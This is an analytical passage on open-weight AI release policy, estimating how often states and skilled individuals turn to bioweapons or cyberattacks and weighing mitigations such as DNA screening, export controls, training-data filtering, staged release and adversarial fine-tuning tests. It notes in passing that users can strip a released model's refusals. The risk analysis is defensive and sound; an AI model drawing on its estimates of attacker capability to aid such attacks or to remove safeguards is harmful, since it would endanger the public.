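Few states have ever sought biological weapons. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif's introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* cites a study of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing them since 1915. The study concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. There were about 120 states on average over the period, so roughly 0.2% of them started a programme each year, a tenth of the illustrative shift rate. About four in ten of the suspicions were probably wrong,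 so a rate based on accusations would be nearly twice the true one.

A state that starts a programme may not be willing to use the weapons, and large-scale use has been rarer than programmes. According to Cross and Carus, the only case was Japan's use against China in the Second World War. But researchers are most likely to miss secret programmes, so the 0.2% figure could be too low.

Cross and Carus write that intent in this field is "highly contextual and liable to change as circumstances evolve." They say elections, coups and revolutions can change it, as can a new threat, a shift in strategy, competing demands for money, diplomatic pressure and public exposure. In a chapter of *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane describe similar motives. A state may suspect that a rival has a programme, want a weapon for covert attacks, or see biological weapons as a cheaper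 deterrent than nuclear ones.

Individual scientific advisers also pushed several governments into developing biological weapons, with only vague ideas about how armies would use them. One was Frederick Banting, the Canadian who had shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin. In Nazi Germany, the SS worked on offensive biological weapons even though Hitler had explicitly forbidden it. A government's declared policy is therefore an incomplete guide to what people inside the state will do with model weights that any of them can download.

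Some states also gave up their programmes. The United States and the other Western countries had ended theirs by about 1970, without a revolution. Cross and Carus attribute the end of the Rhodesian, South African and Iraqi programmes largely to regime change. That explanation fits Rhodesia and South Africa better than Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003, and military defeat and UN inspections seem to have done more to end the programme.

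Researchers disagree about why so few states have wanted these weapons. Michelle Bentley, another contributor to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, emphasizes a taboo rooted in people's revulsion. Cross and Carus think the main reason is that the weapons have not been very useful, and they argue that states readily sign treaties against weapons they don't want anyway. If Bentley's explanation is right, an open-weight model that makes the weapons easier to develop may not change what states want. But if states have held back because the weapons weren't useful, a model that made them more useful could remove that restraint, and releasing it would raise the shift rate.

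Cross and Carus see little reason to think that recent advances in biology and AI will start an arms race, and the number of suspected state programmes is low by historical standards. But they accept that capabilities can shape intent. Their evidence comes from a period when biological weapons were of little military use, so it is a weaker guide to what states would do if the weapons became more useful.

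### Cyberattacks in wartime

War can change how a state uses a capability much faster than a change of regime can. The clearest measurements come from cyberattacks, because states carry them out all the time and technology companies count them.

Google's *Fog of War*, a report from February 2023, found that Russian government-backed attackers increased their targeting of users in Ukraine by 250% from 2020 to 2022, and of users in NATO countries by over 300%. Google's security company Mandiant also saw a larger number of destructive attacks in Ukraine in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years, which implies a monthly rate at least 24 times as high as before. Russia had been attacking Ukrainian networks since at least 2014, so this was an already hostile state becoming much more willing to do damage.

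Cyberattack counts from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. The security company Radware reported a 700% rise in attacks on Israel within two days of Israel's first strikes. Many of these were attempts to overload websites, and some came from activists whose links to Iran's government were unclear. Nozomi Networks, which monitors industrial systems, attributed 28 attacks on American companies to known Iranian groups in May and June, up from 12 in March and April. Nozomi's numbers are small, and its May and June count begins several weeks before the war. Security companies also benefit from reporting alarming increases, and they may look harder for attacks once a war has begun.

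A model with a single shift from benign to hostile leaves out escalation by states that are already hostile. If a war quadruples the number of attacks such a state carries out, the harm from a tool that helps with each attack also rises about fourfold. The exposure formula gives a year of hostility the same weight in peace and war, so it understates the danger from states heading towards war and overstates it for hostile states that mostly hold back.

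A provider of a closed model might have had some warning, since, according to Google, Russian operations had already begun to increase in 2021. But the destructive attacks peaked around the start of the invasion and then slowed, so a provider that took three months to recognise the change and close the attackers' accounts would have acted after the worst of the first wave.

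## How often skilled people and groups turn to mass violence

A government's change of aims usually leaves a public record, such as a coup or a declaration of war, but a scientist or a religious group can turn to violence without outsiders noticing for years. Few skilled people are known to have attempted mass murder with biological or chemical weapons, so estimating how often skilled people turn to mass violence requires combining those few cases with data on ordinary extremists, who mostly use guns and bombs.

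### Aum Shinrikyo's turn to violence

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo had the most extensive known non-state biological weapons programme, according to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*. Shoko Asahara started the movement as a small yoga school in 1984 and gave it its name in 1987. It attracted graduates of some of Japan's best universities. Seiichi Endo had studied viruses and genetic engineering as a graduate student in Kyoto, and Masami Tsuchiya had studied chemistry at Tsukuba. Kenichi Hirose finished top of his applied physics class at Waseda in 1987, published a paper on superconductivity that year, and began to wonder whether his knowledge could help society.

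These recruits joined a movement with no public record of violence. In February 1989, members secretly killed a follower who wanted to leave, and that November they murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990, and all of them lost. The group set up its first weapons laboratory the same year. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* blames the election defeat for the group's turn to violence. But the group had already killed four people, so the defeat may explain the larger scale of its later plans better than it explains the violence itself.

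Aum's biological attacks failed. In 1990, members sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin at several sites in and around Tokyo, and nobody noticed. An anthrax release in 1993 injured no one. The group's attacks with sarin, a nerve agent that Endo and Tsuchiya helped make, were deadlier. In June 1994, members trying to kill judges hearing a case against the group released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995, Hirose and four others released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring about 1,000.

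Aum took about six years to go from yoga school to weapons laboratory, and another five to reach the subway attack. Hirose went from publishing physics to mass murder in less than eight years. Anyone assessing dangerous people in 1987 would have had no reason to include him. He and the other scientists already obeyed Aum's leader, so when the leader's intent changed, he could redirect the whole team without each member having to become violent independently.

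The case also suggests that biological attacks are rare partly because they are hard to carry out, not only because few people want to. Aum had money, scientists and a strong wish to kill, and Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses insiders' accounts to analyse the group's difficulties in making its weapons. Poor planning also limited the harm. Transformer reports that the subway attack could have killed hundreds of people if the group had carried out its original plan. A capable AI model might have helped Aum with both making weapons and planning. Nobody noticed the group's 1990 attacks, so they did not provide the early warning that Scott Alexander expects from small failures.

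Aum cannot supply a rate, because nobody knows how many other groups had similar skills and stayed peaceful.

### A suspected insider

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI first pursued the scientist Steven Hatfill, but the government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then focused on Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared charges. In February 2010, the FBI and the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

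The scientific evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Investigators used genetic tests to link the anthrax to a flask in Ivins's care. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work and reported in February 2011 that the results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the FBI's case or judge whether Ivins was guilty, and no court ever ruled on his guilt.

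If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government had trusted with anthrax for years and honoured for his vaccine work in 2003, two years after the letters. But he may have been a danger that the Army overlooked rather than a safe employee who changed. A panel led by a psychiatrist who advised the FBI concluded in 2011 that his medical records should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The FBI also suggested that he wanted to create alarm to revive a struggling vaccine programme, which is a different aim from killing as many people as possible. If the FBI was wrong, investigators never found the attacker, and the case provides no evidence about how a trained person turns to violence.

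Published model weights would have added little to what Ivins could do, because he already had the training, the equipment and the anthrax. They could matter more to a biologist with general training who lacks some specialised skill.

### How long radicalization takes

Data on ordinary extremists are much better. The largest American source is PIRUS (Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States), a dataset run by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It includes violent and non-violent extremists of all ideologies since 1948. *Empirical Assessment of Domestic Radicalization (EADR)* (Jensen and LaFree, 2016) analysed its first 1,473 people and found that radicalization often takes several months or years.

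START's *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists* (2018) found that, among Americans who tried to join foreign wars, the average time from first exposure to extremist beliefs to a first attempt to travel fell from about 18 months in 2005 to 13 months in 2016. START suggests that social media sped up the process, but the average varied a lot from year to year. The data contain only 116 people whose sole extremist activity was foreign fighting, or about ten a year, so chance could explain much of the change.

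Experts disagree widely about how quickly people radicalize. In *Toward a Behavioral Model of "Homegrown" Radicalization Trajectories*, Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2016) quote an FBI official who thought the opportunity to intervene was "a matter of days, not weeks," while social scientists tend to think in years. To measure the timing, they worked backwards from the arrest or attack of each of 68 Americans convicted of offences inspired by al-Qaeda, dating the first appearance of 24 behaviours linked to extremism. The method depends on people showing their beliefs, and they accept that lone attackers may not.

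Suppose that people who turn to violence are typically ready to act 13 to 18 months after they first encounter extremist ideas. An equally capable open model usually arrives within four to ten months of a release, so someone who first encountered those ideas on the day of the release would probably have another such model available by the time they were ready. A single release therefore adds little to the danger from people who start to radicalize after it, but more to the danger from people who had already started. This reasoning does not help a government deciding whether to allow all such releases, because it assumes that other open models will follow.

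### Educated extremists

Jensen and LaFree found that low education is no more common among the extremists in PIRUS than among Americans in general. According to START, most come from middle-class backgrounds and have at least some college education. A degree evidently doesn't keep people out of extremism, though it may make violence less likely. In START's *Comparing Violent and Non-Violent Offenders* (2023), which included 1,903 violent offenders, people with advanced education were significantly less likely than other extremists to plan or commit violence.

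*Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* compares about 100 violent extremists with about 100 non-violent ones and finds that similar shares had completed higher education before radicalizing, 14% of the violent group and 16% of the others. These figures are low partly because many of the extremists were young, and 59% of the violent group were in education while they radicalized. Of the 57 whose studies the researchers could trace, 28 dropped out during that time. Radicalization therefore often interrupts the training that would have made someone capable, which fits Amodei's argument that ability and motive seldom go together.

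For *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected information on 404 members of violent Islamist groups, mostly from Muslim countries. Of the 284 whose education they could establish, 196 (69%) had attended university. Of the 178 whose subject of study they knew, 78 (44%) were engineers, a much higher proportion than engineering's share of students in those countries. Only a handful had studied natural sciences.

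Gambetta and Hertog attribute this to a combination of two causes. Many engineers in the Middle East had expected good careers and could not find them, and engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers. Engineers were not overrepresented in their sample of extremists from Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find work. If they are right, a slump in the job market could radicalize many skilled people at once. However, their sample includes only known members, and they did not know what more than half of them had studied. They also measured the share of extremists who were engineers, which is very different from the share of engineers who become extremists.

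PIRUS has a similar limit. START warns that the dataset cannot be used to predict who will radicalize, because it has no comparison group of people who did not radicalize. The dataset also relies on public sources, has many gaps, and was not designed to include every case before 2019.

A rough rate can be estimated for people with US military backgrounds, a large population with relevant training. START's *Radicalization in the Ranks* (2024) counted 730 who committed extremist crimes from 1990 to 2023, or about 21 a year. Assuming an average of 25 million living veterans and serving members, that is a little under one per million a year. The count misses anyone who was never caught, but it also includes crimes far less serious than mass murder, so the rate of attempted mass murder must be much lower.

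### Counting people with the means and the motive

The most detailed attempt to estimate how many people might try to cause an epidemic comes from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only individuals and very small groups who might make a virus, leaving out states, larger organisations and anthrax. The model multiplies six quantities:

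- the number of people with a given education and enough money, roughly $10,000 to $100,000;
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police;
- the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year;
- the chance that a release would kill at least 10,000 people;
- the number of deaths if it did.

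The table shows Righetti's central estimates for the first four quantities. The last two rows are products of these estimates, on the assumption that people without the necessary skills try as often as people who have them.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
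| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| People with money and intent, per year | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2 |
| People with money, intent and ability, per year | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

On these figures, two or three people a year have both the money and the intent to make an epidemic virus, but only about one in 300 of them could succeed. Nearly all the people with the intent are in the two groups with the least skill. The benign-intent argument, that most capable people have no wish to attack, therefore only partly explains the small number of attacks. Attacks are also few because most of the few people who want to carry one out are not capable of it.

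The estimate of two or three a year may be too high. Righetti found only 13 cases in a database of people who sought biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and a separate search found about two science graduates who might have switched to an epidemic agent. People who expect to fail may also be less likely to try. But police stop some plots without announcing them. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

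Righetti estimates that 89,000 people worldwide could currently make and release a virus, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000, and that there is about a 1% chance each year that one of them tries. These totals come from simulations that draw on the full range for each quantity, so multiplying the central estimates doesn't give exactly the same results. The estimated chance of an epidemic is about 0.15% a year, with an expected 2,000 deaths a year. The most uncertain input is the share of people who would try. For biologists with PhDs, its 90% range is 0.03 to 3 per million.

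Righetti then imagines an AI model that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps them plan an attack. Hong and colleagues' trial found no sign of such a large effect in mid-2025 models. In Righetti's scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05% a year, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups less likely to attack. The expected toll rises by 12,000 deaths a year, to 14,000. That increase is about an eighth of Greenblatt's figure for open models that help amateurs. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their typical estimate for the same scenario was 8,000 deaths a year.

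If one release caused this whole increase and nobody fixed the problem, we would expect about 0.09 extra epidemics over the release's useful life with a decay rate of d = 0.1, and about 0.013 with d = 0.7.

The scenario also doubles the rate of attempts among people without biology PhDs, because it assumes they are more likely to try something that looks achievable. A model could therefore change people's intent as well as increase what hostile people can do. Righetti also assumes that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. On that assumption, a model that cut the work from a year to three months would quadruple the number who continue to the end, even if nobody new wanted to attack.

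### Why so few people try

The practitioners who spoke to Olvera for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* think there have been few attacks mainly because biological weapons are hard to make and work badly. Attackers would struggle to choose their victims, as Amodei mentions, and they also can't control when a virus spreads or vaccinate their own side without revealing the plan. People who want to do harm usually choose something cheaper and more predictable, such as a gun or a bomb. AI makes those attacks easier too, so Olvera argues that it does not yet make biological weapons a much more attractive choice.

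The choices of terrorist groups mostly support this account. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person. The account fits lone attackers less well. They have fewer allies to protect, and one who wants attention may choose a weapon because nobody has used it before. It also fits Aum less well, because the group kept trying for years despite cheaper options.

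Estimates of how many people are capable differ even more than estimates of intent. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists, removed those without the right skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000, or up to three times as many if industry is included. Michael Montague, another biosecurity researcher, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people and ended with 40 to 70, because he thought very few have the hardest laboratory skills and only one in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for long enough. If about a quarter of the capable people in Righetti's estimate are in the United States, there would be around 22,000 of them there, close to Sharkey's upper figure and hundreds of times Montague's.

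If Montague is right, a model that taught the hardest skills could enormously increase the number of capable people, although it would not give anyone private access to a laboratory. Montague's estimate of today's danger is the smallest, so it leaves the most room for AI to increase that danger.

The anthrax letters allow a crude check on the rate of intent. If about 100,000 American academic biologists worked in each of the past 25 years, one fatal attack in those 2.5 million person-years is a rate of 0.4 per million a year, close to Righetti's 0.3 for biologists with PhDs. With a single case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 2.2. The comparison also assumes that a biologist sent the letters, and it sets successful attacks with any agent against Righetti's count of attempts to start an epidemic.

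### Crowds and single states

Shifts in intent matter differently in a large population than in a state, because the number of people who turn hostile depends on how many are capable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one capable person in a million turns hostile each year. If 30,000 people are capable, the expected number of new hostile actors is 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. If three million are capable, it is three a year, and the chance that nobody turns hostile in a given year falls from 97% to 5%.

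The number of people who will turn hostile, out of the three million, is fairly predictable, even though nobody can predict which ones will. Over ten years, about 30 would do so, and the actual number would usually be between 20 and 40. Meanwhile, some hostile people would give up, die or go to prison. If each stayed hostile for a year on average, there would be about three hostile people at any time, both on the day of a release and ten years later. Individual shifts roughly cancel out, so the current rate is a good forecast of the future rate as long as conditions stay the same.

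A single state's intent does not average out as it does across a crowd. If a state has a 2% chance of turning hostile each year, it will almost certainly still be friendly next year, but when it does turn, all its laboratories and soldiers turn with it. Its present friendliness is little guide to how bad that would be. The benign-intent argument is dangerous for states because a particular actor may change, and for crowds because the release itself may make many more people capable, a few of whom will be hostile at any time.

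Doubling either the number of capable people or the rate at which they turn hostile doubles the number who are hostile. But AI could change the number of capable people much more than the rate. Righetti's scenario multiplies that number by eleven, and the example above multiplies it by a hundred. Past changes in rates of violence have mostly been smaller. Murders in the United States rose by nearly 30% in 2020, an unusually large jump for one year. Righetti cites a larger change in jihadist attacks in the West, which rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. About half of those attackers had no connection to a group, so even people acting alone can follow a common trend.

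A forecast based on today's rate would therefore be wrong if many people became hostile for the same reason. Besides the imitation that Greenblatt fears, Olvera suggests that large economic disruption could leave more people angry enough to consider biological weapons. If either tripled the rate in the example, three million capable people would produce nine new hostile actors a year instead of three, while 30,000 people would produce fewer than one a decade.

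Organised groups can also be exceptions to the pattern, because their members may turn hostile together, like the blocs of allied states in the earlier example. Aum's scientists also had shared money, complementary skills and someone to direct them.

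## What can still be done after intent has changed

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop a government that turns hostile after a coup from using the model. Others then have to limit the damage by controlling other things an attacker needs, such as computers or biological materials, or by making targets harder to attack.

These measures would have to work very well to replace recall. In the example of 20 friendly governments, with a shift rate of 2% a year and d = 0.1, expected hostile exposure was about 33 actor-years for open weights and 0.8 for access that a provider ends three months after a shift. With open weights, exposure would still be about 17 actor-years if other measures stopped half the hostile use after those three months, and about 4 if they stopped 90%.

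### Removal from hosting sites

Taking a model down mainly affects people who don't have it yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published in August 2025, says that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. A government that downloaded the weights while it was friendly would still have them, but a person who joined a violent movement after the takedown would at least have to look for a copy.

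The institute also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that the harmful one becomes obsolete sooner. This should work for ordinary users, who want the newest model and don't need its dangerous abilities. A hostile user has good reason to keep the old one, so a replacement may reduce the number of copies in circulation without having much effect on d, the rate at which the added harm falls.

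Licence terms are weaker still. They might deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but they are unlikely to deter a military junta. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

Companies that run open models for paying customers have more influence. A small group that can't afford its own accelerators for a model like Kimi K3 has to rent them or pay a host. The host can vet its customers and cut them off, much as the provider of a closed model does. But the group could move to a less careful host, or use a smaller model that runs on its own computer.

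### Export controls on weights and computers

Khawam argues that export controls need the right chokepoint. A published file is a poor one because copies can already be found abroad. The US export category for model weights did not cover open models in practice, which Tech Policy Press links to the difficulty of containing their distribution after publication. The US government removed the category in November 2026.

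A government could still apply controls before publication. One article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse. Another warns that shutting down American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. China could also restrict its own releases. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads October's draft controls as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, although it isn't doing so now.

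Computers are a better chokepoint because they are physical and someone has to supply them. Until recently, a company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could often rent them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a path of least resistance for such customers. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security brought in a rule that it says should stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

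According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies based in, or owned from, Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. One Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

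Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. If these were H100s, they would total about one million units, or a twelfth of the threshold. The rule may therefore restrict a Chinese company that trains models or serves millions of users, but a customer who wants to run one copy of a very large open model could stay under the threshold. The rule also depends on where the customer's company or its owner is based, so it does not cover a militant cell registered as a business in an allied country.

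The rule partly addresses changing intent because, according to Morrison Foerster, it applies again if a data centre changes how it uses its chips, even if their current owner had no part in the original sale. The United States could also add a country to its embargo list after a coup. Unlike a published model, chips can thus stay under a supplier government's legal authority for years after a sale.

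That authority has little effect on a new government that inherits a working data centre, but one that relied on rented computers abroad could lose access to them within weeks. Two friendly governments with the same downloaded model may therefore pose quite different risks if they turn hostile, and a developer that assesses only the model would miss this difference.

Chip controls also affect how quickly substitutes arrive. Commey notes that the controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. If they do slow the next generation of open models, the old releases will matter for longer.

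### Screening and defences

Some attacks need materials that a model cannot supply. The DNA screening that Greenblatt favours compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, so it does not depend on when the customer became hostile.

Screening DNA orders would mostly stop novices and lone scientists who depend on commercial suppliers. A state can build its own equipment for making DNA, and an insider may already have the organism, as the FBI believed Bruce Ivins did. Tse and colleagues list mandatory screening among the measures that make a society more resilient. Screening does not prevent hacking, which requires only a computer and a network connection.

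Defences such as software patches, vaccines and better disease surveillance protect against states as well as individuals, and they work even if nobody notices that intent has changed. If they doubled d from 0.1 to 0.2, so that the added harm halved every three and a half years instead of every seven, exposure from the 20 governments would fall from 33 to about 9 actor-years. That is a larger reduction than stopping half of their hostile use after three months.

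Doubling d would be hard, though. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives software flaws found with the help of AI, checks them and passes the most urgent to government and the operators of critical infrastructure. Commey reports that Gold Eagle has begun taking in and ranking flaws but has published nothing on how quickly anyone fixes them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

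A developer can do more before release, while it still controls the model. Users can easily train away a released model's refusals, but teaching a model dangerous material it never learned is harder.

The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving text related to biological threats out of some models' training data. To find that text, they flagged documents containing certain technical terms and then used a classifier to judge them. To simulate an attack, they then trained the finished models on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) over 10,000 training steps.

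The filtered models still resisted this kind of retraining. The UK AI Security Institute reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective against it as defences added after training, and did not significantly reduce the models' other abilities. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put the filtering at less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. Some of them also worked on the *Deep Ignorance* study.

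Filtering has limits. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The filter also removed many harmless documents. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues tested, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues think filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. It is still unclear whether it can work for hacking.

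Filtering training data suits the problem of changing intent because developers don't have to predict who will become hostile, and every copy of the weights has the same gap in knowledge. But it protects much better against a novice than against a state. A government with its own weapons scientists could supply the missing material from its files, and might need the model more to speed up its work than for knowledge. Filtering would also make the model less useful to biologists working on medicine, who far outnumber the people it is meant to stop.

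Tse and colleagues describe another idea that would come closer to restoring recall. A developer could encrypt parts of a model so that it runs only on hardware that obtains a key, and then refuse the key to a hostile user. Nobody has shown that this works for the most capable models. If it did, peaceful users would also depend on whoever held the keys, and many of them choose open weights to avoid that dependence.

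### Testing modified versions

Because users can change a released model, a developer needs to know what its most dangerous modified version could do. The UK AI Security Institute rates filtering and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for managing open weights. Tse and colleagues explain that questioning the original model shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it. Testers can get closer to the worst case by modifying the weights as an attacker would.

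OpenAI's test of gpt-oss followed this approach. Such a test measures what an attacker could do with the tools available at the time. To cover a government that turns hostile in five years, testers would have to allow for cheaper computing and better software, perhaps by giving themselves a much larger budget than any current attacker is likely to have. They can't test with tools that don't exist yet, so a good result should count for less as the years pass.

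### Staged release

A developer can also publish a model in steps, which lets it recall the model until the last one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the largest version 264 days after announcing the model. Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, approved security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, including through an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations.

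Staging gives the developer time to learn about the model and its present users, but it covers few future changes of intent. If each of the 20 governments has a 2% yearly chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one does so is about 25% within 264 days and 86% within five years. Most of the danger from changing intent therefore comes after the last stage, when the developer can no longer withhold the weights.

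Staging can still reduce that later danger if defenders use the time to build protection that lasts. Commey calls a period in which only selected defenders have the model a defender-first window. It gives them a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ a year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is:

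μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction at the front is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of these two events happens before the window closes.

In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average to deploy (a rate of 0.5 a year), while adversaries take an average of three months to find substitutes (a rate of 4 a year). A one-year window succeeds only about 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps, since even an endless window would succeed only one time in nine. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the one-year figure to about 20%. With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a window of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time.

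Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. The formula describes a single typical deployment. It leaves out defences that don't work, organisations that never install them and selected defenders who leak the model. Some of those defenders could also turn hostile later. A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by giving defenders access through its own servers, as a closed provider would.

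Even a successful window protects against later shifts in intent only if the defences last. Suppose the protection blocks 80% of the model's added harm on the day of public release, with d = 0.1. If it never weakens, exposure from the 20 governments falls from 33 to about 7 actor-years. If it fades at a rate of 0.5 a year, halving roughly every 17 months, exposure falls only to about 32.5, because most of the governments that turn hostile do so after the protection has largely gone. For an actor already hostile on release day, the same fading protection cuts exposure from 10 actor-years to 8.7.

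A patch for one flaw may last as long as the software does, but new software brings new flaws, and vaccine stocks expire. A developer that justifies a release by the head start it gives defenders should therefore say who will maintain the defences in five years and who will pay for them.

### Tiered frameworks and the missing time horizon

Since 2025, several proposals have tried to match how openly developers release a model to how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary*, which the Centre for Future Generations published in July 2025, makes openness depend on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety." Developers would open a model only with credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. The executive summary does not specify how long they must remain able to do so. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute described a range of options between closed and open, with developers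 monitoring how people use a model at each stage before a final release. That monitoring could reveal a change of intent, but only among early users and before the final stage.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 is more detailed. Besides its green, yellow and red zones, it has developers weigh four factors together: where people will use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. Only the last factor, society's resilience, reduces the risk, and developers assess it "at the time of release." That assessment may become outdated while the release remains permanent, because resilience may rise as defences improve or fall as they lapse.

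The framework sets no time horizon and doesn't cover users whose aims change. It calls for developers to review periodically whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold for release, and that would be a natural time to reconsider intent too. If a model moves into the red zone after release, responsibility shifts to hosts, defenders and others in the wider ecosystem, but the framework doesn't specify who would decide that a model had moved there after a coup.

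Commey comes closest to filling the gap, proposing a release memorandum that would name a decision horizon, list the groups affected and state what would reopen the decision. The suggested triggers are new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users have removed safeguards and a failure to deploy promised defences. They do not include a change in anyone's intent. Adding that would take one more line, though someone would also have to decide which changes count.

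### A release review with intent scenarios

A review that accounts for changing intent could start by basing its horizon on how long the model is expected to remain useful to an attacker. A fixed period works badly. With a shift rate of 2%, the first five years contain about 87% of the expected hostile exposure if d = 0.7, but only about 10% if d = 0.1. The review could instead look ahead until only a tenth of the original added harm remains. This would take about three years at d = 0.7 and 23 years at d = 0.1, and would cover roughly 70% of the exposure in both cases.

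The reviewers would then choose a few scenarios, including one in which nobody's intent changes. The table gives four others for a model with a five-year horizon. It is based on rough rates from the records of coups, wars and bioterrorism, and on the assumption that four of the 20 governments are unstable autocracies. The figures for individuals do not account for any help from the model.

| Scenario | Assumption | Chance within five years | What could still limit the attacker |
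|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile coup | Four unstable friendly states, each with a 1.25% yearly chance | 22% | Defences, and limits on new or rented chips |
| New war | Twenty capable states, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of starting one | 39% | Defences installed before the war |
| Radicalised specialist | A 1% yearly chance that a capable person attempts to cause an epidemic | 5% | DNA screening, hosting companies and police |
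| Wave of imitation | The specialist rate triples for the whole period | 14% | The same, if they can handle more cases |

For each scenario, the reviewers would estimate its probability (p), the harm open weights would add compared with closed access (H), and the share of that harm the remaining measures would prevent (m). If the scenarios don't overlap, the release passes when its extra benefit B is greater than the sum of p × H × (1 − m) across scenarios.

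Suppose B is 10 and only the coup and the specialist matter, each with an H of 60. The new government has its own computers, so later measures prevent only 10% of the harm it would do, while screening and hosts prevent 70% of the specialist's. The expected harm is about 11.9 from the coup and 0.9 from the specialist. The total of 12.8 exceeds B, so the release fails. If the developer filters the training data, the expected harm might fall by 80% for the specialist but only by a third for the government, which can restore some of the missing knowledge. The total is then about 8.1, and the release passes. With these invented numbers, reviewers should concentrate on the coup, because better DNA screening could have reduced the first total by at most 0.9, and the release would still have failed.

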